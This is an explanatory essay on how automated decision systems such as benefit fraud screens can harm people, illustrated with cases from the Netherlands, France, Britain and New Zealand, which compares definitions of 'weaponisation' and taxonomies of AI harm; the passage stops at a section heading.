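# Weaponised machine learning in everyday systems: unintended harm and deliberate misuse

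## How everyday automated decisions are made

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Governments and companies use it to choose which benefit claims to check, order the posts in a social media feed, sort job applications, and estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. An *everyday system* is any software in ordinary civilian use that makes or shapes decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning.

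Automated decision systems sometimes harm people. Someone may use one to do so deliberately, or an agency with good intentions may run one that leaves thousands of families without a payment they were due. People call both cases "weaponised", although they differ in who is to blame and what would have prevented the harm.

Sorting out such cases requires some knowledge of how the systems work. Benefit fraud is a useful example because journalists and auditors have examined how several of the systems work and governments keep building more. US states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to catch errors in food-stamp applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, a large benefit, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select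 Universal Credit Reviews* reports.

### A fraud screen from start to finish

A hypothetical county pays housing support to 50,000 households, some of which receive money they are not entitled to. The county has enough inspectors to check a few hundred files a month, so it asks its data team to build a screening tool to choose which ones.

The team needs past cases, each with an answer attached, called its *label*. Together with the managers who commissioned the screen, it has to decide what the label records. Fraud is hard to use because it means that the claimant intended to deceive, which a file rarely establishes, so agencies use something they can find in their records. Rotterdam marked its past investigations "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but the "yes" cases included people who had broken a rule unintentionally, as the newsroom Lighthouse Reports found when it analysed the city's model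 (*A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*). In the Dutch welfare data used in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020), a person has the label 1 if a municipality demanded repayment of unlawful benefit, and everyone else counts as honest, including people who were never investigated. The current model at Caf, France's family-benefits agency, predicts an overpayment of at least €600 running over at least six months, rather than fraud (*Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026*, 2026).

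Each of these labels is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of what its designers care about. Even a sensible proxy can differ from that underlying concern. The previous French model had the same target, and only 7% of the checks it prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. A badly chosen label can also hurt people even when the model predicts it accurately. Suppose the county copies the French label.

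The team next chooses whose files the model will learn from and which facts about those people it will use. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, which were cases that staff had already chosen to look into. More than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged about 7% of beneficiaries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If caseworkers tended to suspect the wrong people, the model could learn to do the same. The French agency used 12,000 files that it had selected at random and then checked, which takes inspectors' time but avoids this problem.

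Rotterdam used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The French agency dropped nationality, gender and address, and kept other sensitive variables only where benefit law could explain a link with overpayment. Some people have little data recorded about them. Togo used mobile phone records to find poor people for emergency cash during the pandemic, and Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026) notes that 15% of individuals lived in households without a phone. They risked missing out on the cash however accurate the model was.

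*Training* is the step at which a program fits a formula to the labelled cases. The French agency uses logistic regression, which is simple enough to work by hand. It gives each case a number *p* between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

Each *x* is a fact about the household (for example, 1 if it has a student child and 0 if not) and each *b* is a weight. The program adjusts the weights until the numbers for the past files fit their labels as closely as possible. Officials determine the weights only indirectly, by choosing the label, the files and the facts.

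Each weight multiplies the odds. Suppose a widow in the county has a 20-year-old son at university, and the rest of her file gives her a 10% chance of carrying the label, or odds of 1 to 9. In the French model for the period before the agency began pre-filling income declarations, a student child multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a child over 19 multiplies them by 1.5 again. Her odds become 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, so her *score*, the model's output for a new case, is 0.20. The agency says this is because grown children move house, change status and take jobs, and parents forget to declare it. Her score rises even though her son has done none of these things and she has declared everything. Rotterdam's model was much more complex, with 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, and every tree corrected for the mistakes of the one before, but it also produced a number between 0 and 1.

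A score of 0.20 is the likelihood that the widow has committed fraud, not a measure of how fraudulent she is. In XYZ's *Machine Learning Harassment*, the design researcher Caroline Sinders made the same point about Perspective, a Google tool that scores online comments. A score of 42% does not measure how toxic a comment is, but the everyday users she surveyed did not know what the figure referred to.

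Before a score affects anyone, someone must set a *threshold*, the score above which the agency acts. Amsterdam's was 0.56. Rotterdam ranked every recipient and referred the top 10%, on average about 1,000 people a year. A cut-off of this kind flags the same share of people no matter how honest they are. The French agency has no automatic cut-off. Its inspectors get a list in descending order of score and may depart from that order, for instance to plan a sensible round of home visits. The county's managers choose 0.18 because it yields about as many files as the inspectors can handle. The widow scores above that but is a *false positive*, a person flagged by a system who does not have the property it looks for. If the scores are accurate, four in five households with her score are also false positives.

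Managers or legislators usually decide what happens after a flag, and that separate decision matters more to the widow than anything the data team did. In Amsterdam, a flag led to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. DWP runs a model on requests for advances, the early payments that tide people over until their first Universal Credit money arrives. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a member of staff decides on each high-risk request, and the median delay for those approved is one day. The county, by contrast, stops the widow's payment until she proves her case.

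Agencies tend to answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. DWP's written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) is that it uses no machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the advances model, which refers requests for a payment decision, but readers could easily take the answer to mean that DWP uses no model at all. How much the person adds depends on how heavily they rely on the model's flag. The ethics committee of Cnaf, the national fund that builds the French model, discussed a real risk that a decision would count as automated despite a person's involvement if the score determined the outcome. To guard against this, DWP hides the score from its staff and mixes control-group cases in with the high-risk ones without telling staff which is which.

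### Who does what

The *developer* builds a system, the *deployer* puts it into use, the *user* operates or interacts with it, and the *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. In the county these are the data team, the county itself, the inspectors and the widow. One body can fill several roles. DWP lists no third party in its record, so it is both developer and deployer. Its staff are users, though they do not know they are using the system.

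Roles can also change or overlap. Rotterdam built its model with the consultancy Accenture and took over development in 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center, so who was responsible for the model when it flagged someone depends on the year. In Denmark, the company NNIT develops fraud-control algorithms to specifications from ATP, the body that builds the models for the country's benefits authority, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. NNIT writes the code, but ATP makes many of the choices about what it should do.

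The person an automated decision is about often never uses the system and may not know it exists. They also cannot take their business elsewhere. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) treats being unable to opt out of a system as a risk factor in its own right, because people in that position are more likely to be harmed by it, and to be harmed repeatedly.

### Feeds and chatbots

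A ranking feed also uses scores, but it scores posts for each user rather than scoring the user. When someone opens the app, a model estimates how likely they are to click on, reply to or keep watching each candidate post, and the app uses these estimates to order the posts. The training labels come from users' past behaviour, not from a caseworker. Engagement serves as a proxy for whatever the company hopes people get out of the feed, or for advertising revenue. The feed affects users through many small exposures, so they have no single decision to appeal against. Anyone who posts can try to work out what makes a post rank higher.

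A chatbot's developer trains a model to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of writing, then adjusts it to give useful answers. Much of the text it produces after that depends on what the user types, and the user may want help with homework or with harassing a former partner. A chatbot can also control access to services. Tan and colleagues describe a welfare office that replaces its staff with automated agents trained on the prestige form of a language, although the people who most need the office speak only a colloquial form.

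### Learned models and fixed rules

Some everyday systems apply a *fixed rule*, a test that people wrote in advance, rather than one learned from data. Fixed rules have caused some of the best-known failures.

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, tried to find parents who had moved abroad but were still claiming Child Benefit. The Home Office matched airline data against claimants' records and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been away for more than 12 weeks. After a few early checks, HMRC stopped the payments immediately and wrote to ask for proof of residence. But the airline data recorded intended travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the Irish land border also appeared not to have returned.

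HMRC knew that travel data alone could not settle where a claimant lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs of a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC had only temporary staff for the rollout, so it judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, as the National Audit Office, the public auditor, explains in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Officials made that decision at an operational level, and no single senior person was responsible for the scheme. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. The auditor estimates that 38% of the cases investigated were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the drop to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without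 warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. An internal HMRC report had defended suspending payments first, partly on the grounds that it would prompt people to get in touch, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

Nothing in that chain needed machine learning. It differs from the French model in where the criterion comes from. Somebody wrote "12 weeks", and anyone can read it and argue with it, whereas nobody at the French agency wrote "1.5". This matters for blame, because one can ask whoever wrote a rule for their reasons. But people chose the data, the cut-off and the consequence in both cases, and a parent whose money has stopped cannot tell which kind of system stopped it.

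Agencies also use automatic data matching alongside learned models. Caf reports making 31.5 million checks in 2024. Of these, 92% were automatic corrections based on data exchanged with other bodies, and only 166,000 came from the learned model. An inquiry into learned models alone would miss nearly all of these checks, but it would cover many of the more intrusive ones, because the model prompted 46% of on-site inspections.

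### What counts as harm

Studies of software risk have mostly asked what could go wrong for the organisation that develops the software. Tan and colleagues cite a well-known list of twelve risks, of which only safety concerns anyone else. For decision subjects, harm has to include lost money, lost liberty (a court may rely on a risk score when it decides on detention), damage to health from refused care or prolonged strain, and loss of standing. Loss of standing is the easiest to overlook. Fraud investigators in Rotterdam reportedly sifted through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes, and someone they later cleared may have lost no money. Because harm can occur without financial loss, compensation is a poor measure of it. The Child Benefit affair would look trivial by that measure, since HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people by April 2026.

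A New Zealand case shows how hard it can be to classify such a harm. A new law required many beneficiaries to confirm their circumstances every year, and officials at the Ministry of Social Development did not realise that it needed an explicit exemption for the winter energy payments of pensioners and veterans. The ministry wrongly suspended 16,720 of those payments. Staff and clients raised the problem for three months and were told that the system was operating as intended under the legislation, "which was technically correct", according to a government review described in the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. One could call this a failure, because nobody wanted pensioners to go without, or say that the system did exactly what the law required. If an official had deliberately left out the exemption to hurt the pensioners, the payments would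 have stopped in the same way, but most people would call that misuse. When an everyday system injures someone, what decides whether it was misused, failed, or did what its makers built it to do?

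## What it means to call an everyday system a weapon

Some people would say that the New Zealand ministry weaponised its payment system, and others would use the word only if an official had stopped the payments on purpose. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what makes something a weapon, and partly because the meaning of "weaponise" has changed since engineers coined it.

### From missiles to metaphor

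*Weaponize* began as jargon among American missile engineers. According to Slate's *Everything Is Weaponized Now. This Is a Good Sign for Peace*, the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example dates from 1957, when the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun applied the word to ballistic missiles. Herrman (2017) points out in *If Everything Can Be ‘Weaponized,’ What Should We Fear?* that the army had always meant its rockets for war, so weaponising one meant finishing it rather than converting something peaceful.

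Over the following decades people applied the word to germs and chemicals, then to space, and after 2001 to drones and computer networks. Many of these things had peaceful uses too, so weaponising came to suggest turning something peaceful into a weapon. The sociologist Greggor Mattson (2020), in *Weaponization*, dates the figurative use to around 2003. Since then, saying that someone has weaponised a thing has usually meant accusing them of dragging it into politics when it should have stayed neutral or peaceful. By 2017 people were talking about "the weaponization of everything". Mattson calls the metaphor nostalgic, because it contrasts an unpleasant present with a better past and leaves out the conflicts of that past.

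The word "weaponised" suggests that a system was once peaceful, which fits some software better than others. A map for finding one's friends has an innocent purpose that a stalker can corrupt. But an agency builds a fraud screen to pick out people and take money back from them, so the screen had no earlier peaceful use. Anyone who calls it "weaponised" needs to explain what changed or use the word in a sense that doesn't imply a change.

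### Four definitions

For seventy years, English judges have been deciding when ordinary objects count as weapons under the *Prevention of Crime Act 1953*, which makes it an offence to have an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. The Act defines an offensive weapon as any article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", or one that the person carrying it intends for that use. Whether an object is a weapon therefore depends on the purpose of the person who made, altered or carried it.

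The ability to cause injury is not part of the statutory definition of an offensive weapon. The trial judge in *R v Samuels* told the jury that articles were offensive weapons if they were capable of causing injury, a test that most of the contents of a kitchen would meet. In response, the Court of Appeal set out the statutory wording, which it called "straightforward and simple".

A judge can sometimes infer the maker's purpose from the object. In *R v Vasili*, the trial judge relied on an item's "functions and features" to conclude that someone had made it to injure people. A hammer or a crutch has no such features, so the prosecution must prove what the person carrying it intended, and when. In *R v Kalinga*, which the Court of Appeal considered in September 2026, a man in a street fight took a crutch that a passer-by handed him and hit his opponent with it within a second or two. He was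 guilty of assault, but the court quashed his conviction for having an offensive weapon. Sir Gary Hickinbottom (2026) explained that taking up the crutch and forming the intention to use it were part of the assault itself. By contrast, a man who had walked 30 metres to a brawl with a cricket bat, meaning to use it, was guilty of both offences.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American security policy should stop measuring an AI system's danger by the computing power behind it. It defines weaponisation as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially contribute to any of these effects. Because capability alone is enough, a system can meet this definition without any intent to use it this way.

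Because "or" joins the two conditions, a system has to meet only one of them. A model meets the first when a terrorist group uses it to plan a poisoning, but not when a researcher uses it to study toxicology. A system that can design new pathogens meets the second whatever its developer intended. Gupta and Reddie add the second condition because intent is hard to prove and a rule based on intent alone would not prevent enough harm. To limit its scope, they require that the system can do the harm as it stands or after low-cost modifications, which excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets. They are writing about national security and leave broader civilian harms aside, so applying their definition to a benefits office takes it outside its intended field. Doing so is still a useful test of whether capability could replace purpose in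 deciding what counts as a weapon.

Cade Diehm's *On Weaponised Design* (New Design Congress, 2018, revised 2020) is about everyday platforms that harm their users while "performing entirely within expected behaviour". In 2017 Snapchat introduced a map that showed a user's location to her followers each time she posted. Using a friend's posts and Google's street photographs, a technology reporter worked out in a few moments which apartment the friend lived in. The friend had not realised that her phone was sharing her location. The same year, Twitter stopped notifying harassment victims when someone added them to a malicious list. It meant to spare them distress, but the change let harassers compile and share lists of targets without the targets knowing. Twitter reversed it within hours.

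Diehm thinks this usually happens because designers plan for an ideal user and neglect how someone could exploit a feature. Sometimes a team ignores complaints, or the designers do the harm themselves. Diehm's examples of designers doing harm include Facebook's experiments on users' emotions without their consent.

One of the cases in Diehm's essay has no attacker. In 2014 Facebook's Year in Review used an algorithm to select users' pictures and placed them in a festive design. It showed the web developer Eric Meyer pictures of his daughter, who had died of cancer that year. Meyer wrote that Facebook had designed the feature for a happy user who had had a good year. His case fits the definition at the start of the essay, which covers harm to users "within the defined bounds of a designed system", but not a narrower definition later on, which covers designs that fail to account for abuse or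 that directly empower attackers.

The best-known definition comes from *Weapons of math destruction*, by the mathematician and data scientist Cathy O'Neil (2016). O'Neil calls a model a weapon of math destruction if it is opaque to the people it describes, works against their interests, and can grow to affect very large numbers of them. The definition does not require anyone to have intended the harm.

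Her first case is a teacher rating system in Washington, D.C., which had what she calls "a laudable goal", to improve the city's schools. The district rated its teachers and dismissed those with the lowest ratings. Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade, had excellent reviews from her principal and from parents. But half of her rating came from a model that estimated how much she had improved her pupils' test results, and that score was so low that the district dismissed her in 2011, along with 205 others. Wysocki came to believe that teachers at her pupils' previous schools had corrected their answers, so the children arrived with inflated marks and then appeared to decline under her. Newspapers later found a high level of erasures on tests at 41 of the district's schools, including one that had sent her many of her pupils. A district official conceded that the numbers might have been wrong,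 but said that the evidence was inconclusive and that the district had treated her fairly. The district had no way to find out whether the teachers it dismissed were bad.

O'Neil admits that she applies her criteria loosely. Prisoners can sometimes see the risk scores that she calls opaque. She includes some small models because they could grow. Many of her models also help people, for instance by shortening some prison sentences while lengthening others. In practice, she mostly classifies models by the damage they do. The philosopher Owen King similarly remarks, in a Loyola University Chicago review of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, that such models are easier to recognise by their effects than by their causes.

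### The definitions applied to three cases

The four definitions give different results for the Snapchat map, the Year in Review and the hypothetical county's fraud screen, even if one ignores that the 1953 Act concerns articles people carry in public and that a location map needs no AI.

| Definition | Snapchat's map | Facebook's Year in Review | The county's fraud screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prevention of Crime Act 1953*: made, adapted or intended for causing injury | Only if someone plans to injure a person with it | No, because nobody meant to injure anyone | No, because the county meant to find overpayments |
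| Gupta and Reddie: intentional use or immediate capability | Yes if a stalker uses it, and arguably before that, because it makes a victim easier to find | Not by intention, and by capability only if any distress counts | Not by intention, and by capability only if the strain of losing money counts |
| Diehm: harm while the system performs as expected | Yes | Yes on the wider wording, no on the narrower | Doubtful, because the widow is not a user |
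| O'Neil: opacity, scale and damage | Doubtful, because it does not score or sort anyone | Doubtful, because the damage is a painful moment and not a lost job or a longer sentence | Yes, if 50,000 households is enough or other counties could copy it |

The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Lord Widgery, then Lord Chief Justice, explained in 1975 that the criminal law could already deal with people who attacked others with weapons. Parliament passed the 1953 Act to stop people from carrying them. Gupta and Reddie also want governments to act before an attack. A definition for that purpose has to depend on what someone intends or what a thing can do, because no one has been hurt yet. O'Neil and Diehm start from people who have already been hurt and ask what hurt them.

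Only O'Neil's definition clearly covers the widow. Diehm writes as a critic of user experience design, where the person to protect is the phone's user, not someone affected by a software decision. One could extend Diehm's definition to cover her without much trouble, but the gap shows how easily people who study software can overlook those it makes decisions about.

Capability is a poor test of whether an everyday system is a weapon. Almost anything that affects people can distress them, so a definition that combined capability with a broad idea of psychological harm would count every exam result as a weapon. Gupta and Reddie avoid this by defining psychological harm narrowly, to cover such things as targeted propaganda and deepfakes on a scale designed to incite violence or disrupt civic life. Their capability test makes much less sense for a slideshow than for a system that could help to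 kill thousands of people, where waiting to learn someone's purpose could be disastrous.

### Does a weapon need someone to aim it?

King also objects to O'Neil's choice of word. The damage in her examples is typically accidental, whereas ordinary weapons typically cause damage that somebody intends, so he finds the term "a bit misleading". One can turn his remark into an argument:

1. A weapon needs someone to aim it, meaning someone who wants to harm a target with it.
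2. When harm is unintended, nobody has aimed anything at the people who suffer it.
3. So "weaponised" misdescribes a system that does unintended harm.

The first premise is too strong as it stands. A missile in its silo is a weapon even if nobody has chosen a target, and a landmine is a weapon even though the soldier who laid it may never learn whom it injures. In both cases the target can be vague or not yet chosen, but somebody still built the missile to destroy things and the soldier still laid the mine to injure someone, so neither example shows that a weapon can exist without any purpose to harm. A weaker premise, requiring only that somebody make, alter, keep or use the thing to do harm, would be close to the 1953 Act and still strong enough for the argument.

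If a weapon needs a purpose, the fact that a system keeps hurting people is evidence that it is a weapon, but not proof. The popular claim that a system's purpose is what it does treats such effects as proof, and English courts once did something similar. In 1958 a judge considered a boy who had taken a knife to break into a cinema and then threatened the caretaker with it. The judge thought that what the boy had done with the knife was enough to show why he had it. Later courts took this to mean that using an article to injure someone proved an earlier intention to do so. Lord Widgery rejected that reading in 1975, as Hickinbottom recounts. The use of a thing is evidence of what its owner intended, and a court has to weigh it with all the other evidence.

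The second premise, that nobody has aimed the system at anyone, is false in many cases that people call weaponised. Most of Diehm's examples involve an attacker. Snapchat's designers presumably did not want its map to reveal anyone's address to a stalker, but the stalker does. Calling the map weaponised therefore describes the stalker's use of it accurately but misrepresents what the designers intended. O'Neil also mentions models that search for customers for extortionate payday loans. The lenders would probably say that they want to make money, not cause misery, but they are certainly choosing to target desperate people.

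The fraud screen is a harder case because the county does have a target, people who cheat, and wants them to lose money. The widow resembles a bystander whom a soldier has mistaken for an enemy. The soldier did not mean to hurt a bystander but was certainly using a weapon. O'Neil writes that those who run the models see people like Wysocki as "collateral damage", and the comparison suggests that a system can be a weapon even when it harms someone nobody wanted to harm.

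Taking back money from people who were not entitled to it is arguably not an attack on them. A bank that freezes a thief's account is not using a weapon, and freezing the wrong account by mistake does not change that. This argument seems right when an investigator follows up a flag by writing to ask for a payslip. It is less convincing when an agency stops the money first and asks questions afterwards. HMRC argued that stopping Child Benefit would prompt parents to get in touch. That relied on the loss of the money, or the fear of it, to make parents act, including those who had done nothing wrong, so the pressure was deliberate even though HMRC did not want to hurt them.

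So the argument works against a literal claim, but it doesn't settle whether "weapon" is a good metaphor. Someone who calls Washington's teacher model a weapon is not using the word as a court would, and O'Neil, whose title is a pun, would probably agree.

### Objections to the metaphor

Some critics complain that overuse has weakened the word. Herrman observed that within a single year writers had described social media as weaponised by Barack Obama, ISIS, brands, and trolls who made explicit threats of violence. People applied the word both to speech that might incite violence and to criticism of that speech. He called it "a shortcut to false equivalence" and thought the confusion tended to favour people who were actually violent. If a tactless slideshow and a stalking campaign both count as weaponisation, readers can't tell from the word alone which one warrants calling the police. National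 Review (2018) argued that in politics, people who complain that someone has weaponised their principles tend to mean that others have applied those principles more consistently than they would have liked.

Slate was more optimistic in 2016, suggesting that violent metaphors spread as actual violence declines, since people arguing about weaponised "safe spaces" are not arguing about nuclear warheads. But the literal and figurative uses can grow together. In 2017, Herrman could point to consumer drones used as weapons in Mosul and a nerve agent used in a Malaysian airport.

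For everyday systems, a more serious complaint is that the word implies malice. Temple Law School's *It's Time to End the 'Weaponization' Claim* urges lawyers and politicians to stop talking about "weaponized prosecutions", because the damage to public discourse is "likely incalculable". Accusing officials of malice when they made a mistake is unfair to them, but it can also let them off too easily. If a campaigner says that the New Zealand ministry weaponised its winter payments, the ministry can truthfully reply that nobody wanted pensioners to go cold. The discussion then turns to motives instead of the better complaint, that the ministry dismissed its own staff's warnings.

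The main defence of the metaphor is that it makes people pay attention. *War metaphors in public discourse* (Matlock, Thibodeau and Flusberg, 2018) argues that war metaphors carry an urgent, negative tone that catches attention and prompts action. Wysocki did not get that attention. O'Neil complains that data scientists lose sight of the people their models affect and treat them as an acceptable rate of error. "False positive" is a useful term, but it describes what happened to the widow as a fact about the county's model, while "weapon" at least suggests that somebody was hurt.

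The metaphor can also draw attention to features that an attacker could exploit. Diehm wants designers to learn from security researchers, who practise *threat modelling* by asking who might want to do harm and how a system could help them. For Twitter's lists, this would have meant asking what a harasser could do once his targets stopped receiving notifications. Critics worked this out almost at once, so Twitter could presumably have done so before the launch.

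Threat modelling would not have helped Eric Meyer, because nobody was threatening him. Facebook needed to ask how its slideshow would look to someone whose child had died. Wysocki's district likewise had no enemy to guard against and needed to check its scores against other evidence of good teaching. *The Devil You Don’t Know*, another review of O'Neil's book, published in Comment, makes a comparison that fits these cases better. It likens the models to the pesticide DDT, whose damage went unnoticed until Rachel Carson traced it. A pollutant can injure people nobody targeted, and governments can measure and limit it without first finding someone to blame.

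The metaphor therefore helps most when there is an attacker and can mislead when there is none. This fits Flusberg and colleagues' view that blanket statements about whether a war frame is useful are misguided. Vilnius University's *Speaking of the Devil* takes a similar position on world politics, arguing that because talk of war can help create the conflict it describes, it should be used with care but not outlawed.

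### The strict and the broad sense

Much of this trouble comes from using "weaponisation" for two different claims. In the *strict sense*, it means that someone uses a system to harm a target. In the *broad sense*, it means that a system seriously harms people through its normal operation, whether or not anyone wants it to.

A stalker who finds a victim through the Snapchat map weaponises the map in the strict sense. A group that files false reports to get someone's account suspended weaponises the reporting system in the same sense. The journalist who found her friend's apartment did not weaponise the map, although she used it just as a stalker would. The teacher model in Washington, the county's fraud screen and the New Zealand payment system are weaponised only in the broad sense. Facebook's Year in Review belongs with them if Meyer's distress counts as serious harm, which is a matter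 of judgement.

The two senses can overlap. When the stalker uses the map, it is working normally and someone suffers serious harm, so both senses apply. Some harms fit neither sense. If a power cut delays everyone's benefits for a week, nobody is using the payment system to hurt claimants, and the system is not operating normally.

The two claims also need different evidence. To show that someone weaponised a system in the strict sense, an accuser has to establish what that person intended, perhaps from messages or preparations. To show it in the broad sense, the accuser only has to establish that people suffered serious harm while the system was running normally. The broad claim is easier to prove, but it is weaker evidence of blame, because it is equally true of a county that had no way of knowing about the widow and of one that knew and stopped her payments anyway.

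## Misuse, accident and structural harm: the three-way division

A county whose fraud screen has hurt somebody needs to know the cause to decide what to change. Researchers who study the risks of AI have mostly sorted harms by cause. In the late 2010s they commonly divided harms into misuse by a person and accidents in which the system went wrong.

### The older split

Security engineers and policy analysts drew the line between misuse and accident in different places. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written partly for software teams, calls a failure intentional if an active adversary tries to subvert the system, for instance by corrupting the examples it learns from. It calls a failure unintentional if the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". A stalker who finds his victim on Snapchat's map does not subvert the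 system, and the map correctly shows where she is. Read literally, these definitions make his case an unintentional failure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a version of the division that fits the stalker's case better. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. An accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

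Separating misuse from accidents is useful because the two seem to need different remedies. People who worry about misuse try to keep dangerous tools, and sometimes research findings, away from anyone who would abuse them, while those who worry about accidents try to build systems that cope with unfamiliar conditions and that humans can understand.

### Looking past the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. Governments then turn to ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for the culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and someone could have broken it earlier.

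Their main example is the crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have saved the pedestrian. More engineers, or more capable ones, might have, but they would have faced the same pressures.

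In the Uber case, competition and office politics affected what people did with a technology. A technology can also change people's situation. Before the First World War, European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped start and widen the war, even though nobody misused the railways and they worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

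*Structural harm* is harm that comes from the way systems, incentives and institutions interact, and that would remain even if any one actor behaved differently. The Uber crash may not meet this definition, because the pedestrian would probably have lived if one engineer had insisted on leaving the brake on. But the pressure to take risks would still have created a good chance of some other crash, so the risk of a crash was structural.

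This is compatible with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, which offers structure as a perspective that complements the other two, not as a third category. They say it can help to explain events that first look like ordinary accidents or misuse. The Uber crash can therefore be an accident that also had structural causes. Anyone who treats the three as rival categories has to choose one, and so leaves out either the fact that the brake was switched off or the engineers' reason for switching it off.

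Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to one of the three categories. One dimension is intent. Another is whether the harm follows directly from its cause or emerges from feedback loops and small failures in a complicated system, which people often call structural harm. A risk can therefore be both intentional and structural.

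If the three categories are used to sort every harm, they also leave some people out, such as the honest widow whose payment the hypothetical county stopped. The screen did what the county meant it to do, so her loss was not an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Calling it misuse because the county acted unethically would put the county's managers in the same category as the stalker. Her loss was not structural either, because a single manager could have prevented it by letting payments continue until an inspector had read the file.

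### Five ways to divide the same harms

Later schemes fill some of these gaps. *TASRA* (2023) classifies harms to whole societies, and includes harms to individuals if they are widespread enough. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts harms that have already happened. Google DeepMind published a scheme for very advanced AI in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* 2026, an expert review for governments, has one for general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

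| Scheme | What decides the category | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Whether one looks at a person, a system or the situation around them | Misuse, accident, structure |
| *TASRA* | Whose actions led to the harm, whether they acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately | Diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation, state weaponisation |
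| Google DeepMind | Whether the harm comes from a user's aims, from a system pursuing something its developer did not want, from an error, or from many parties interacting | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks |
| *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | Whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a faulty system or the spread of AI through society | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks |
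| Hoffmann | Whether anyone intended the harm, and how it came about | Intentional: harm by design, misuse, attacks. Unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, integration harm |

Chin, who surveys many such lists, finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective", but some choices suit everyday systems better than others. The difference between misalignment and a mistake means little for a fraud screen like the French one, because a formula with fixed weights can give a wrong answer but does not pursue goals. The widow is again hard to place under the *International AI Safety Report*'s headings, because nobody was malicious and the screen did not malfunction.

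*TASRA* first classifies harms by accountability. If no institution is mainly responsible for a harmful technology, the case counts as diffusion of responsibility. This happened in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. If an institution is responsible, the category depends on what its people expected and wanted. One of these categories, wilful indifference, is missing from the other four schemes. *TASRA* illustrates it with a fictional company whose software learns to win users by making them cause problems for each other. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing the strategy, which is profitable.

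New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development similarly dismissed its staff's warnings about the suspended winter payments. The resemblance is imperfect because the ministry did not profit from the suspensions, and those who dismissed the warnings may have believed that the system was working properly. But classifying the harm only by whether anyone wanted pensioners to lose money leaves out the fact that staff had pointed out the problem.

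*TASRA* also acknowledges that a taxonomy isn't useful just because it covers every possible case, as its own branches are meant to. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. A division is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests ways to prevent them.

Of the five classifications, only Hoffmann's accommodates the widow's case fairly naturally. She defines *integration harm* as an unintended side effect of putting a working system into a setting it does not suit, such as a scheduling tool that saves a coffee chain money but leaves its staff with unpredictable hours. The county's screen works about as well as its managers expected, but it hurts the widow because they connected it to an office that stops payments first and checks afterwards. Because a false positive is an error, the case could also be classed as an AI failure.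 Hoffmann's classification permits both, since she allows one incident to have several mechanisms.

### What counts as misuse

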